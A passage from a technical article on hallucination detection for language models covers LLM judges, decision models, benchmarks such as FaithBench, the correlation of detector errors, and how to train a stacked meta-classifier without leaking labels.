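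### Getting a score from a judge

A judge's prompt contains the source, the text to check and the criteria. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) told GPT-6 Astra to judge only from the evidence and to mark a claim unsupported if any important part was missing, contradicted, exaggerated, or wrong about a number or date.

A judge's simplest output is a one-word verdict, which gives a meta-classifier little information. All texts with the same verdict get the same score, so the AUROC equals the balanced accuracy. A judge that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of supported texts scores 0.80 on both.

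A finer score can come from asking the judge for a probability, or from repeating the question and taking the share of "unsupported" verdicts. Five repeats allow only six different scores, though, and a judge that misreads the source may do so every time. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark (2024) instead averages over three judges from different companies, although different judges also share some mistakes.

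Token probabilities give a continuous score from a single call. If the model assigns 0.63 to "unsupported" as the next word and 0.27 to "supported", the score is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70. But this method needs access to the probabilities, and Do Rosario and Atef found that OpenAI's interface does not return them for GPT-6 Astra.

In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and generate no text. The user writes the question, as with an LLM judge, but the output resembles a classifier's. Do Rosario and Atef tested one called Jev on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Its probabilities separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.87. Its confidence separated its correct verdicts from its mistakes less well, with an AUROC of 0.72. The second AUROC indicates how useful Jev's confidence is for deciding when to rely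 on another detector.

A judge can also check a text one claim at a time. Tamber and colleagues tested this with several models on four datasets, and it mainly helped the smaller models. Average balanced accuracy rose from 62.5% to 68.8% for a MiniCheck model with 355 million parameters, but fell from 73.5% to 71.2% for one with 7 billion. GPT-4o scored 73.0% with a prompt that lists claims, and 76.6% and 77.4% with two prompts that present the whole summary.

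Longer texts may be different. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a system, sold by their company, that checks each part of a claim with two or three models. On news summaries, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, checking each summary as a whole, caught 21. Checking sentence by sentence accounted for eight of the 15 cases that only the full system got right. But the full system also rejected more supported claims. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, it accepted 71% of the supported claims, against 88% for the component model. It often wrongly rejected claims because of a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail.

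### Typical errors of judges

Small changes in a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, the open model Qwen-2.5 72B had a balanced accuracy of 68.8% on meeting summaries with one whole-summary prompt and 83.4% with another. But Llama-3.3 70B did better with the first prompt on the FaithBench summaries, scoring 66.6% against 58.8% with the second.

Judges also differ in strictness, which balanced accuracy can hide. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five decision models and GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model that generates text. Three of the six were almost equally accurate on RAGTruth.

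| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinations missed | Supported texts wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% |

A meta-classifier can learn to give more weight to an alarm from Decider than to one from GPT-6 Sol, whereas a majority vote counts them equally.

Stated probabilities tend to cluster near certainty. When Liu, Xue and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for the probability that each of its verdicts was correct, it answered at least 0.9 in 88% of cases, and those cases included 69% of its errors. For four of the five decision models, only 10% to 30% of errors had a probability that high. Lenz, a fact-checking company, found that models report high confidence in most of their verdicts yet disagree no less often. Confidence was informative only across a whole panel, since the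 models agreed far more often on claims where all of them reported high confidence.

Without a source, a judge has to rely on what it learned in training. If it was trained on much of the same text as the model that wrote the answer, it may share that model's misconceptions. It would then confirm the false answer, probably with high confidence, and asking it again would not help. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six LLMs as judges of answers from real conversations. Most had F1 scores between 50% and 60%, and the best reached 63.9%. Liu, Xue and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 81.6% for GPT-6 Sol on a different set of factual errors. Neither result shows how many of the remaining errors come from shared misconceptions.

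A judge might also favour its own writing, but Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no clear bias towards itself in a small test by Tamber and colleagues. They had three LLMs count the hallucinations in their own and one another's responses. Gemini was lenient in general, finding fewer hallucinations than the other two judges did in every model's responses. In its own responses, it found 31, while the others found 52 and 71. It also ranked one of the other models above itself.

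### FaithBench and FaithJudge

In October 2024, Bao and colleagues published FaithBench to test detectors on difficult cases. They had ten LLMs summarise the same passages and ran five detectors on the summaries: two LLM judges, an NLI model, TrueTeacher and HHEM. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed unsuitable passages, and people labelled all 660 summaries of the remaining 66.

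No detector did well. GPT-4-Turbo had the best balanced accuracy, 57.7%, and a MiniCheck model based on DeBERTa had the best macro F1, 54.9%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's balanced accuracy was 44.9%, worse than guessing.

These figures do not estimate accuracy on ordinary text, because selecting for disagreement removes the texts that every detector gets right. Suppose that five detectors are always right on the easy half of a collection, and that each is independently right 60% of the time on the hard half. Each is then right 80% of the time overall, but only 57% of the time on texts where they disagree. The selection most directly lowers the measured accuracy of the five detectors used to make it. Bao and colleagues warn that the ranking may not hold for ordinary summaries.

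Borderline labels lowered the scores further. FaithBench counts "questionable" passages as hallucinations and "benign" additions as acceptable. Tamber and colleagues left out both groups and used the majority label for the rest. This raised GPT-4o's balanced accuracy with Bao and colleagues' prompt from 56.3% to 62.5%.

Tamber and colleagues' main contribution is FaithJudge, which gives the judge worked examples from the same source. To check one FaithBench summary, the judge also receives the other nine summaries of that passage, with the errors people marked. With o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, against 68.8% for the best method without examples. The gain was smaller on RAGTruth, at about 4 to 10 points depending on the task. With more examples, the judge caught more hallucinations and wrongly flagged only slightly more supported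 summaries.

FaithJudge works only when people have already labelled other responses to the same source. That suits a leaderboard, which gives every new model the same passages, but not a company whose users upload new documents every day. FaithJudge also accepted 50 of 84 "benign" summaries, so it would probably accept the true but unsupported sentence about the Eiffel Tower's three visitor levels.

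Later detectors do well without such examples, though researchers have mostly tested them on other data. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck originally led LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, ahead of much larger LLMs. Hobbs and Hinson report that by 15 November 2026 decision models held the top five places, with average balanced accuracies from 78.5% to 79.5%. The leader was nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs, which also made that MiniCheck model. GauntletScore, which combines three models, also scored 79.5%. Its 95% confidence interval is about two points wide, so the order at the top means little. Hobbs and Hinson also tested a general-purpose frontier model on a tenth of the claims, and it scored 79.6%.

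Scores vary widely between the datasets behind these averages. The leading systems score about 90% on REVEAL, which checks steps in chains of reasoning, but only about 60% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions. Disputed human labels may account for part of the gap.

The table compares the four kinds of detector when they check a text against a source.

| | NLI model | Embedding similarity | Fine-tuned classifier | LLM judge |
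| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Information used** | Pairs of source and generated sentences | One vector per text or passage | Source and output, read together | Source, output, instructions and background knowledge |
| **Training needed** | General NLI data | None for this task | Thousands to millions of labelled examples | None, though labelled examples in the prompt can help |
| **Output** | Entailment probability for each pair, pooled into one score | Cosine | One probability, or a label per token | Verdict, stated probability, share of repeats or token probability |
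| **Typical miss** | Unsupported sentence that one passage in a long source seems to entail | Changed number, date or negation | Error unlike those in the training data | True addition that the source does not contain |
| **Typical false alarm** | Claim whose evidence is split across sentences | Faithful restatement in very different words | Correct text of an unfamiliar kind, such as new code | Fair paraphrase, or a trivial detail missing from the source |

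## Why the detectors' errors only partly overlap

Suppose three detectors each classify 80% of texts correctly, and a majority vote decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three err on the same texts, the vote is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single detector.

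The vote is always right when no two detectors misclassify the same text. It is least accurate when every error is shared by exactly two detectors, since 30% of texts then get two wrong votes and the vote's accuracy falls to 70%. Independent errors and complete overlap both give results between these extremes. The gain from combining detectors therefore depends on which texts each one gets wrong, as well as on how many.

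### Overlap with the true label fixed

Two good detectors tend to give similar verdicts simply because both are usually right. On a data set that is half hallucinations, two detectors that each catch 80% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag 20% of the supported texts will have verdicts with a correlation of 0.36, even if their errors are independent. For two detectors that catch 95% and wrongly flag 5%, the correlation is 0.81. Judged by this correlation, better detectors would look more redundant. A fair measure is how much their errors overlap, calculated separately for hallucinations and supported texts.

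Within one of these groups, let p₁ and p₂ be the two error rates and ρ the correlation between the errors, with an error coded as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of texts that both detectors get wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess due to correlation. Their sum cannot exceed the smaller error rate. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both detectors are wrong on 0.5% of texts if their errors are independent, and on at most 5% if they are correlated. The highest possible correlation is 0.69 rather than 1, because the weaker detector must make some errors that the better one avoids.

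Pooling hallucinated and supported texts can hide a strong overlap between two judges' errors. Liu and colleagues divided the number of texts that both judges got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. For Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol on RAGTruth, the result was 0.13. But most of Decider's errors are missed hallucinations and most of GPT-6 Sol's are false alarms, so most of their errors could not have coincided. The published error rates imply about 104 shared errors, when the maximum possible is about 111. If the judges erred independently within each group of texts, they would share about 34. The two judges behave almost like a single score with two cut-offs, since Decider missed nearly every hallucination that GPT-6 Sol missed, and GPT-6 Sol flagged nearly every supported text that Decider flagged.

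### Two detectors with normally distributed scores

A meta-classifier usually receives scores rather than verdicts. The simplest model of this case assumes that each detector's scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on 0 for supported texts and on d for hallucinations. The difference between the scores of a random hallucination and a random supported text then has mean d and variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

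AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function.

Now combine two scores with weights w₁ and w₂. The averages for hallucinations and supported texts are w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ apart. If the scores have the same correlation ρ within both groups, the variance of the combined score is w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂. The combined separation is the gap divided by the standard deviation:

d = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂).

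Setting the derivatives with respect to the weights to zero gives the best weights, which are proportional to d₁ − ρd₂ and d₂ − ρd₁. Substituting them back gives

d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the first detector has d₁ = 1.5 and the second has d₂ = 1.0, which gives them AUROCs of 0.856 and 0.760 when each is used alone.

| Correlation ρ | Best weights | AUROC with best weights | AUROC of the plain average |
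| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 and 1.0 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 and 0.7 | 0.880 | 0.873 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 and 0.25 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| 0.67 | 0.83 and 0 | 0.856 | 0.834 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 and −0.35 | 0.886 | 0.818 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second detector adds almost nothing, and at ρ = d₂/d₁, here 0.67, its best weight is zero. The plain average does worse than the first detector alone once the correlation passes about 0.39, which is one reason to learn the weights. Even an uncorrelated second detector adds nothing if it has no skill, since the formula returns d₁ when d₂ and ρ are both zero.

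Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine risk factors or test results. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* describes hypothetical populations with two normally distributed predictors, with d values of 0.5 and 1.0. Their combined AUROC rises from 0.770 to 0.795 as the correlation falls from 0.2 to −0.1, and both values match the formula.

In the last row of the table, the AUROC rises again at high correlations, where the weaker score has a negative weight because it serves mainly as a measure of the noise that the two scores share. Subtracting it removes some of that noise from the stronger score. This works only while the noise stays shared. If a meta-classifier learns its weights at a correlation of 0.9 and the correlation on new texts is 0.5, its AUROC drops to 0.772, below the 0.856 of the first detector alone. Such weights are also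 hard to estimate. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, which combines measurements from a stomach test, reports that the best weights vary widely when samples are small. In its simulations, the potential gain from combining markers had diminished by the time their correlation reached 0.7.

Real detector scores are rarely normally distributed, and their correlation may differ between hallucinations and supported texts. A detector may also be useful for only some texts, such as those with numbers. The formula is therefore a guide to how quickly the gain shrinks as overlap increases, but it does not predict the gain for a particular pair of detectors.

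### Sources of difference and overlap

Detectors differ most obviously in the information they use. According to *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), the most suitable information depends on the cause of the error. A consistency score suits gaps in the model's knowledge, while a falsehood the model has learned calls for outside evidence. The paper assigns these causes in retrospect, so they explain why detectors complement each other, but a system cannot use them to choose a detector for a new answer.

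Classifiers trained on different kinds of error also miss different hallucinations. Detectors that check sentence by sentence make different mistakes from those that read the whole source.

Some apparent differences between detectors come only from the cut-off. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares automatic labels with human ones. On answers from Llama-3-8B, an 11-billion-parameter NLI model with an entailment cut-off of 0.5 made 155 false alarms and missed one hallucination, while ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, mostly erred by missing hallucinations. Lowering the NLI model's cut-off to 0.01 reduced its false alarms to 62 but raised its misses to 32. A meta-classifier that receives the raw scores can make this adjustment itself, so opposite errors at fixed cut-offs are weak evidence that two detectors provide different information.

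However, most detectors, including NLI models, text encoders, classifiers and judges, start from language models trained on large, overlapping collections of text. Many classifiers also learn from labels or examples that an LLM produced, so they can inherit its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that LLMs agree more on wrong answers when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. Replacing two detectors with better ones may therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

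Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors in a study by Gorbett and colleagues. They applied linear classifiers to the internal activations of 15 open-weight models to get each model's verdicts on the same claims, then compared the models in pairs. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the models' individual error rates accounted for the rest. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of partner mattered far more than its family.

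Hard texts are another source of overlap. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the decision model Jev was right on 99.8% of the items that 13 other LLM judges all got right, and that errors made by Jev alone were rare. In Liu and colleagues' tests, detectors easily caught contradictions made by inserting a new sentence into a document but often missed those made by replacing an existing one. GPT-6 Sol caught 93% of the insertions and 53% of the replacements, Decider 91% and 32%, and Jev 84% and 29%. People also struggle with hard cases. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues found that agreement between annotators working independently could be no better than chance, though it rose considerably once they discussed their disagreements.

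Wrong labels make detectors' errors appear to overlap more than they do. If a benchmark labels a supported text as a hallucination, every detector that correctly judges it supported is counted as wrong. If two detectors each make independent errors 5% of the time, and they are tested on evenly balanced data in which 5% of the labels are wrong, their measured errors have a correlation of about 0.45, even within each labelled group. Label noise cannot explain all the overlap, though. On a set of simple, carefully curated statements with almost no wrong labels, Gorbett and colleagues still found average correlations of 0.28 between the models' direct verdicts and 0.36 between the classifiers.

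They also propose a method for finding some shared errors without labels. Each detector judges two statements, exactly one of them true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two detectors both accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. The method misses every case in which both detectors accept the false statement and reject the true one. On three of the datasets, once the models' tendency to answer "yes" had been removed, it found 30% to 78% of the errors that their direct verdicts shared. The method could be adapted to grounded checking, since a consistent source cannot support both a sentence and its negation.

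### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) most clearly measures the overlap between LLM judges' errors. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the same 1,000 NLI items as entailment, neutral or contradiction. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority label as the truth. Across the 36 pairs of judges, the average error correlation φ was 0.391.

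A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The average of k independent errors, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/k. If every pair has correlation φ, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)φ. In the formula, n_eff is the number of independent errors whose average would have this same variance. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, about 2.6 here, so even a hundred judges this correlated would reduce the variance less than three independent ones.

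The nine judges tended to be right or wrong on the same items. All nine were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, with the same error rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and all nine wrong on practically none. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent judges. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Kohli used the true labels to pick the best judge, so a user without labelled data might not find it.

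Tamber and colleagues saw a similar levelling off with a smaller panel of judges on FaithBench. With worked examples in the prompt, three judges voting together had a balanced accuracy of 80.7%, and four had 80.2%.

Kohli tested several explanations for the overlap. Grouping the items into three difficulty levels by how much people disagreed explained only 7% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, n_eff was still 2.67. Fixing the true label also made little difference, with n_eff ranging from 1.85 for contradictions to 2.40 for neutral items. Different wording barely changed the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges equivalent to 1.93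 votes.

Better weights did not solve the problem. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Kohli also computed weights from the inverse of the correlation matrix, as in the two-detector derivation. These weights raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on a dataset of preferences between answers. But they lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on an NLI dataset that asks which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, which shows that such weights can be fragile.

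All nine judges are LLMs that read the same two sentences with the same prompt, and the task is NLI rather than hallucination detection. The experiment is good evidence that a larger panel of LLM judges would help little, but it does not test combining a judge with an embedding score or a fine-tuned classifier. If nine detectors of different kinds had an average correlation of 0.20, they would be worth 3.5 independent votes. That figure would still be rough, because n_eff ignores differences in accuracy, which are large between detectors of different kinds.

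### Comparisons across kinds of detector

Few studies have measured how strongly the errors of different kinds of detector correlate. No published study seems to report these correlations for NLI models, embedding scores, fine-tuned classifiers and LLM judges together, among examples with the same true label.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how much detectors' errors overlap. It compared a token-embedding score, a question-answering metric that uses NLI, a classifier trained on dialogue, a general consistency model and GPT-4 as a judge. Most rank correlations between the scores were weak, and on the BEGIN dataset the consistency model had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4. *Comparing Hallucination Detection Metrics for Multilingual Generation* (2024) likewise found generally no correlation between word-overlap and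 NLI scores.

Neither result shows that the errors are independent. Both papers correlate scores over all texts, and two scores can have a low correlation because one of them is poor. For example, the dialogue classifier in Kulkarni and colleagues' study had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.83 on BEGIN but only 0.49 and 0.53 on two parts of HaluEval, about as good as guessing. A weak correlation with GPT-4 on those two parts would be weak evidence that the classifier adds information.

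The same study also shows how overlap can be misleading. On two parts of BEGIN, the correct verdicts of the consistency model and the embedding score overlapped by more than 80%, because both detectors flagged every reply and most of the replies were hallucinations. Checking the supported replies separately would have revealed this, since both detectors were wrong about all of them.

### Consistency, token probability and judges

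For closed-book checking, *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts hallucinations into four categories by whether the model repeats the same wrong answer and whether it gives that answer a high token probability.

| | Answer varies between samples | Same answer in every sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High token probability** | Drift: consistency scores and judges can detect it | Entrenched: only judges can detect it |
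| **Low token probability** | Confabulation: all three can detect it | Knotted: token-probability scores and judges can detect it |

A judge can catch an Entrenched error only if it does not share the misconception, so Chauhan recommends using a judge from a different provider. The experiments used short answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to about 500 questions from each of four datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, Chauhan selected the best consistency score, the best token-probability score and the best judge, and set each one's cut-off to maximise recall minus the false positive rate.

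A hallucination counts as Entrenched when it passes both the consistency and the token-probability cut-offs, so those two detectors miss it by definition. For the same reason, they can disagree only about Drift and Knotted answers. Chauhan acknowledges that these patterns follow from the definitions and relies mainly on comparisons with the judge, whose score is not used to define the cells.

Disagreement here is the share of hallucinated answers on which two detectors give different verdicts. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset left after excluding the dataset of unanswerable questions, disagreement between the judge and either of the other detectors ranged from 0.137 to 0.571. A high value does not necessarily mean that the detectors complement each other, since a coin toss would disagree with any detector about half the time. The measure also excludes false alarms.

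The cell a disagreement falls in shows which detector was right. For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, a set of questions about named entities, 72% of the disagreements between the consistency score and the judge were in the Entrenched and Knotted cells. The consistency score misses every hallucination in those cells, so only the judge caught these. For GPT-4o on the same dataset, 70% of the disagreements were in the Confabulation cell. Chauhan describes this as a cell where the judge can help and consistency cannot, but the definitions imply the opposite, because the consistency score flags every answer in that cell. A disagreement there is therefore a hallucination that the judge missed. This result is better evidence for combining detectors than for relying on a judge alone.

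One worked example contains enough detail to calculate error correlations among answers with the same true label. For Llama-3-8B's answers to the trivia questions in TriviaQA, it compares the NLI-based non-contradiction score with P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

| | 205 hallucinated answers | 295 correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
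| Errors of the non-contradiction score | 63 missed | 58 wrongly flagged |
| Errors of P(True) | 58 missed | 64 wrongly flagged |
| Shared errors | 35 | 29 |
| Shared errors expected if independent | 18 | 13 |
| Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.34 |

These correlations are about as high as Kohli's average for nine LLM judges, although the two scores use different signals. One likely reason is that both scores depend on the same model's confidence. Combining them could still improve detection because their AUROCs are close, at 0.810 and 0.791. Under the normal model, the gain for such a pair would vanish only if the correlation between the scores reached about 0.92.

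*The DECK Taxonomy*, a conference abstract on the same work, suggests measuring disagreement on a small validation set before deciding whether to add other detectors to a judge. A table of shared misses and shared false alarms, like the one above, would be more useful and require no extra labels.

Chauhan also tested the cells against information that doesn't come from any detector. Between 38% and 50% of answers about rarely viewed entities were in the Confabulation cell, as predicted. For popular entities, between 53% and 87% were in the Entrenched cell, but this test had only 45 questions and included correct answers. Correct answers are probably common for popular entities, and those that the model repeats with confidence fall in the same cell as entrenched errors.

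### A shared blind spot

The remaining dataset, SelfAware, consists of questions with no known answer. The models usually answered them anyway, and all three kinds of detector performed close to chance. The best AUROC was 0.587 for Llama-3-8B's answers and 0.528 for each of the other two models' answers. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores were below 0.5, and P(True) had an AUROC of 0.331, compared with 0.675 on TriviaQA.

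Chauhan argues that this failure is unavoidable when a model gives a confident, repeated answer to a question that neither it nor the judge can answer. The argument works for consistency and token-probability detectors, because there is no variation for them to detect. It is weaker for judges, since a judge could recognise that a question is unanswerable without knowing any answer.

The labels also make the result less certain. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a list of phrases such as "I don't know". Between 7% and 12% of answers did. An answer that explained why the question made no sense, without using one of these phrases, could count as a hallucination. The AUROC therefore measures how well a score separates answers with these phrases from all the others. A model may well give a low P(True) to "I don't know" because it is not a true answer to the question, which would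 help explain the reversed score.

Combining detectors did not help. Chauhan compared the best judge alone, the judge with either of the other detectors, and a weighted average of all three. On the held-out half of the questions, the AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. Chauhan's conclusion that no choice of weights would give a result outside this range is too strong if the weights could not be negative, as in Bouchard and Chauhan's tuned average. A negative weight would reverse P(True) for GPT-4o and raise its AUROC from 0.331 to 0.669, though the same weight would worsen results on TriviaQA.

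A different source of information might help more. Chauhan trained a linear classifier on Llama-3-8B's activations, using TriviaQA answers, and tested it on SelfAware. Activations from the last layer gave an AUROC of 0.43, while those from layer 8 of 32 gave 0.63 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.72). That signal is too weak to use alone, and Chauhan recommends identifying unanswerable questions beforehand so that the system can decline to answer or look for evidence.

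## Training the meta-classifier without leaking labels

A meta-classifier learns how much weight to give each detector from examples with known labels. These weights are sound only if each detector is as accurate on those examples as it will be on new texts. A detector is usually more accurate on examples it was trained on, which makes it look more reliable than it is, and most of the training procedure is designed to prevent this.

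### Out-of-fold training

The standard procedure, which Ting and Witten set out in full, relies on cross-validation. Applied to hallucination detectors, it has eight steps.

1. Set aside a test set and leave it alone until the last step.
2. Divide the remaining labelled examples into equal parts, called folds. Five or ten is common.
3. Hold out one fold and train each trainable detector on the others.
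4. Score the held-out fold with these detectors, and with any detectors that need no training.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other folds. Every example then has a score from every detector, and no score comes from a model that trained on that example.
6. Put the scores in a table, with a row for each example and a column for each detector. Add the true labels and fit the meta-classifier.
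7. Train a final version of each trainable detector on all the folds.
8. Run the final detectors and the meta-classifier on the test set.

The scores from step 4 are out-of-fold predictions. A ready-made NLI model or an LLM judge with a fixed prompt does not change between folds, so it needs to score each example only once. With five folds, a fine-tuned classifier needs six training runs, one for each fold and one for the final version.

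To see why the extra runs matter, suppose a classifier and an NLI model each have an AUROC of 0.80 on new texts, with independent errors. If their scores are normally distributed, equal weights give a combined AUROC of 0.88. But if the classifier is a large text model, it can memorise a few thousand training examples. It then separates hallucinations from supported texts almost perfectly on those examples, so a meta-classifier fitted to them gives it nearly all the weight. As a result, the combined AUROC on new texts stays close to 0.80. The final probabilities are also much too extreme, because the meta-classifier was fitted to classifier scores that were almost always right.

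*MultiHaluDet* trains a neural network on an LLM's hidden states, then passes the network's output to several other classifiers. Removing out-of-fold training lowered its AUROC on HaluEval from 98.4% to 88.7%. Across two LLMs and two datasets, AUROC dropped by 9 to 11 points, more than from removing either of the other two components tested. A meta-classifier trained on four scores would probably lose less, because the network in *MultiHaluDet* outputs a long vector, which gives the later classifiers far more opportunity to overfit.

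*MultiHaluDet* also replaces step 7 by keeping the five networks from the folds and averaging their outputs for each new text. With ordinary scores, this has an advantage over training a final detector on all five folds. The final detector would have 25% more training data than the temporary ones, so its scores may differ somewhat from those used to fit the meta-classifier. Averaging is harder to justify with vectors, because the tenth number in one network's vector may not represent the same thing as the tenth number in another's.

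If a detector takes days to train, a faster option is to train it once on part of the labelled data and fit the meta-classifier on the rest. This also prevents leakage, but it leaves fewer labels for each model.

### Less obvious leaks

A ready-made detector can leak labels even if nobody retrains it. *LettuceDetect* (2025) presents a detector trained on RAGTruth, and the open version of Vectara's HHEM also used RAGTruth's training set. Anyone who fits a meta-classifier on that training set will get inflated scores from both detectors. Using other labelled data, or retraining the detectors within the folds, avoids this problem.

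LLM judges can leak labels through their prompts. Any worked examples in the prompt should come from outside the held-out fold. A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that does best on the labelled data has, in effect, trained the judge on that data. Cut-offs should also be chosen without using the held-out fold. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* does this in one of its tests, choosing each similarity cut-off on two folds and applying it to the third.

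Outputs that share a source also need to be in the same fold, since a classifier trained on some of them can recognise the rest. Chen and colleagues avoid this by splitting their training and validation data by source text. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026), which describes an entry in a text-simplification competition, also assigns outputs to folds by document ID.

*MultiHaluDet* keeps the proportion of hallucinations constant across folds but doesn't mention grouping them by question. In its version of TriviaQA, each question appears twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one from a small LLM. A network that has trained on the correct answer could recognise the other as wrong because it is different. The correct answers also come from the dataset and the wrong ones from a model, so the network may be able to tell them apart by style. For both reasons,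 the AUROC of 98% probably overstates how well the system would do on new questions.

CHECK, the medical system in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, has a similar problem. Llama 3.3 70B answered 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials. CHECK computed features such as entropy and the divergence between models from the token probabilities that five LLMs assigned to each answer. It trained a random forest, a logistic regression and boosted trees on these features, and combined their outputs with a second logistic regression using five-fold stacking. The final test set was a random 20% of the answers, so answers about the same trial could appear in both training and test data.

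CHECK's AUROC on this test set was 0.95, but there are reasons for caution besides the shared trials. The training data mixed answers written from a full summary of the trial, which were mostly factual, with answers written from its title alone, which were often hallucinated. A classifier could therefore do well partly by detecting how much context the model had. The same model, Llama 3.3 70B, also wrote the answers, labelled them and supplied some of the features.

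A second test used answers about medical disorders, with hallucinations deliberately generated with GPT-4o. The AUROC was 0.96, which cannot be due to shared trials. However, when the developers split the answers into single claims, the AUROC was 0.90 on the trials and only 0.76 on the disorders. Any benefit from variety in CHECK comes mainly from the five LLMs used to produce the features, since the three learners all receive the same information.

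### Preparing the scores

Some detectors give higher scores to supported text and others to hallucinations. Logistic regression can handle both by learning negative weights, but an average cannot, so the simplest fix is to reverse some of the scores so that a higher score always means a hallucination is more likely. The definition of each score should determine its direction. For example, *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* fixes in advance that lower similarity indicates a hallucination. Choosing whichever direction works better on the test set would leak the test labels, turning an AUROC of 0.45 into 0.55 without improving the detector.

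Scores also have different ranges. Chauhan and colleagues rescale cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1, like their NLI scores. This makes the ranges comparable, but it doesn't make the cosine a probability. In Frias's example of a reversed instruction about a study drug, the cosine was 0.96. The formula (1 + cosine)/2 turns that into 0.98, which clearly isn't a 98% chance that the new instruction is faithful. A better conversion is a logistic regression with the cosine as its only input,

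p = σ(a + b × cosine),

with a and b fitted on labelled training examples. The choice of scale has little effect on decision trees, which only compare each score with cut-offs. It does matter for logistic regression with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, because a score with a narrow range needs a large weight to have any influence.

Once every score is a probability, it helps to convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.20 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. The reason for this step comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose that M detectors give accurate probabilities, that their scores are independent once the true label is fixed, and that a share π of all texts are hallucinations. The correct combined probability p then satisfies

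log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ log(p_m/(1 − p_m)) − (M − 1) × log(π/(1 − π)).

If the detectors provide independent evidence, their contributions add up in log-odds, each with a weight of 1. If the detectors overlap, these weights count the same evidence more than once. With M identical detectors, the weights should add up to 1, not M. A meta-classifier can learn how much to reduce the weights.

*MultiHaluDet* uses this form to combine its classifiers, with weights β_m and an intercept β₀ that it learns from held-out predictions:

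p = σ(β₀ + Σ β_m × log(p_m/(1 − p_m))).

Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds. Limiting every score to between 0.01 and 0.99 keeps the log-odds between −4.6 and 4.6.

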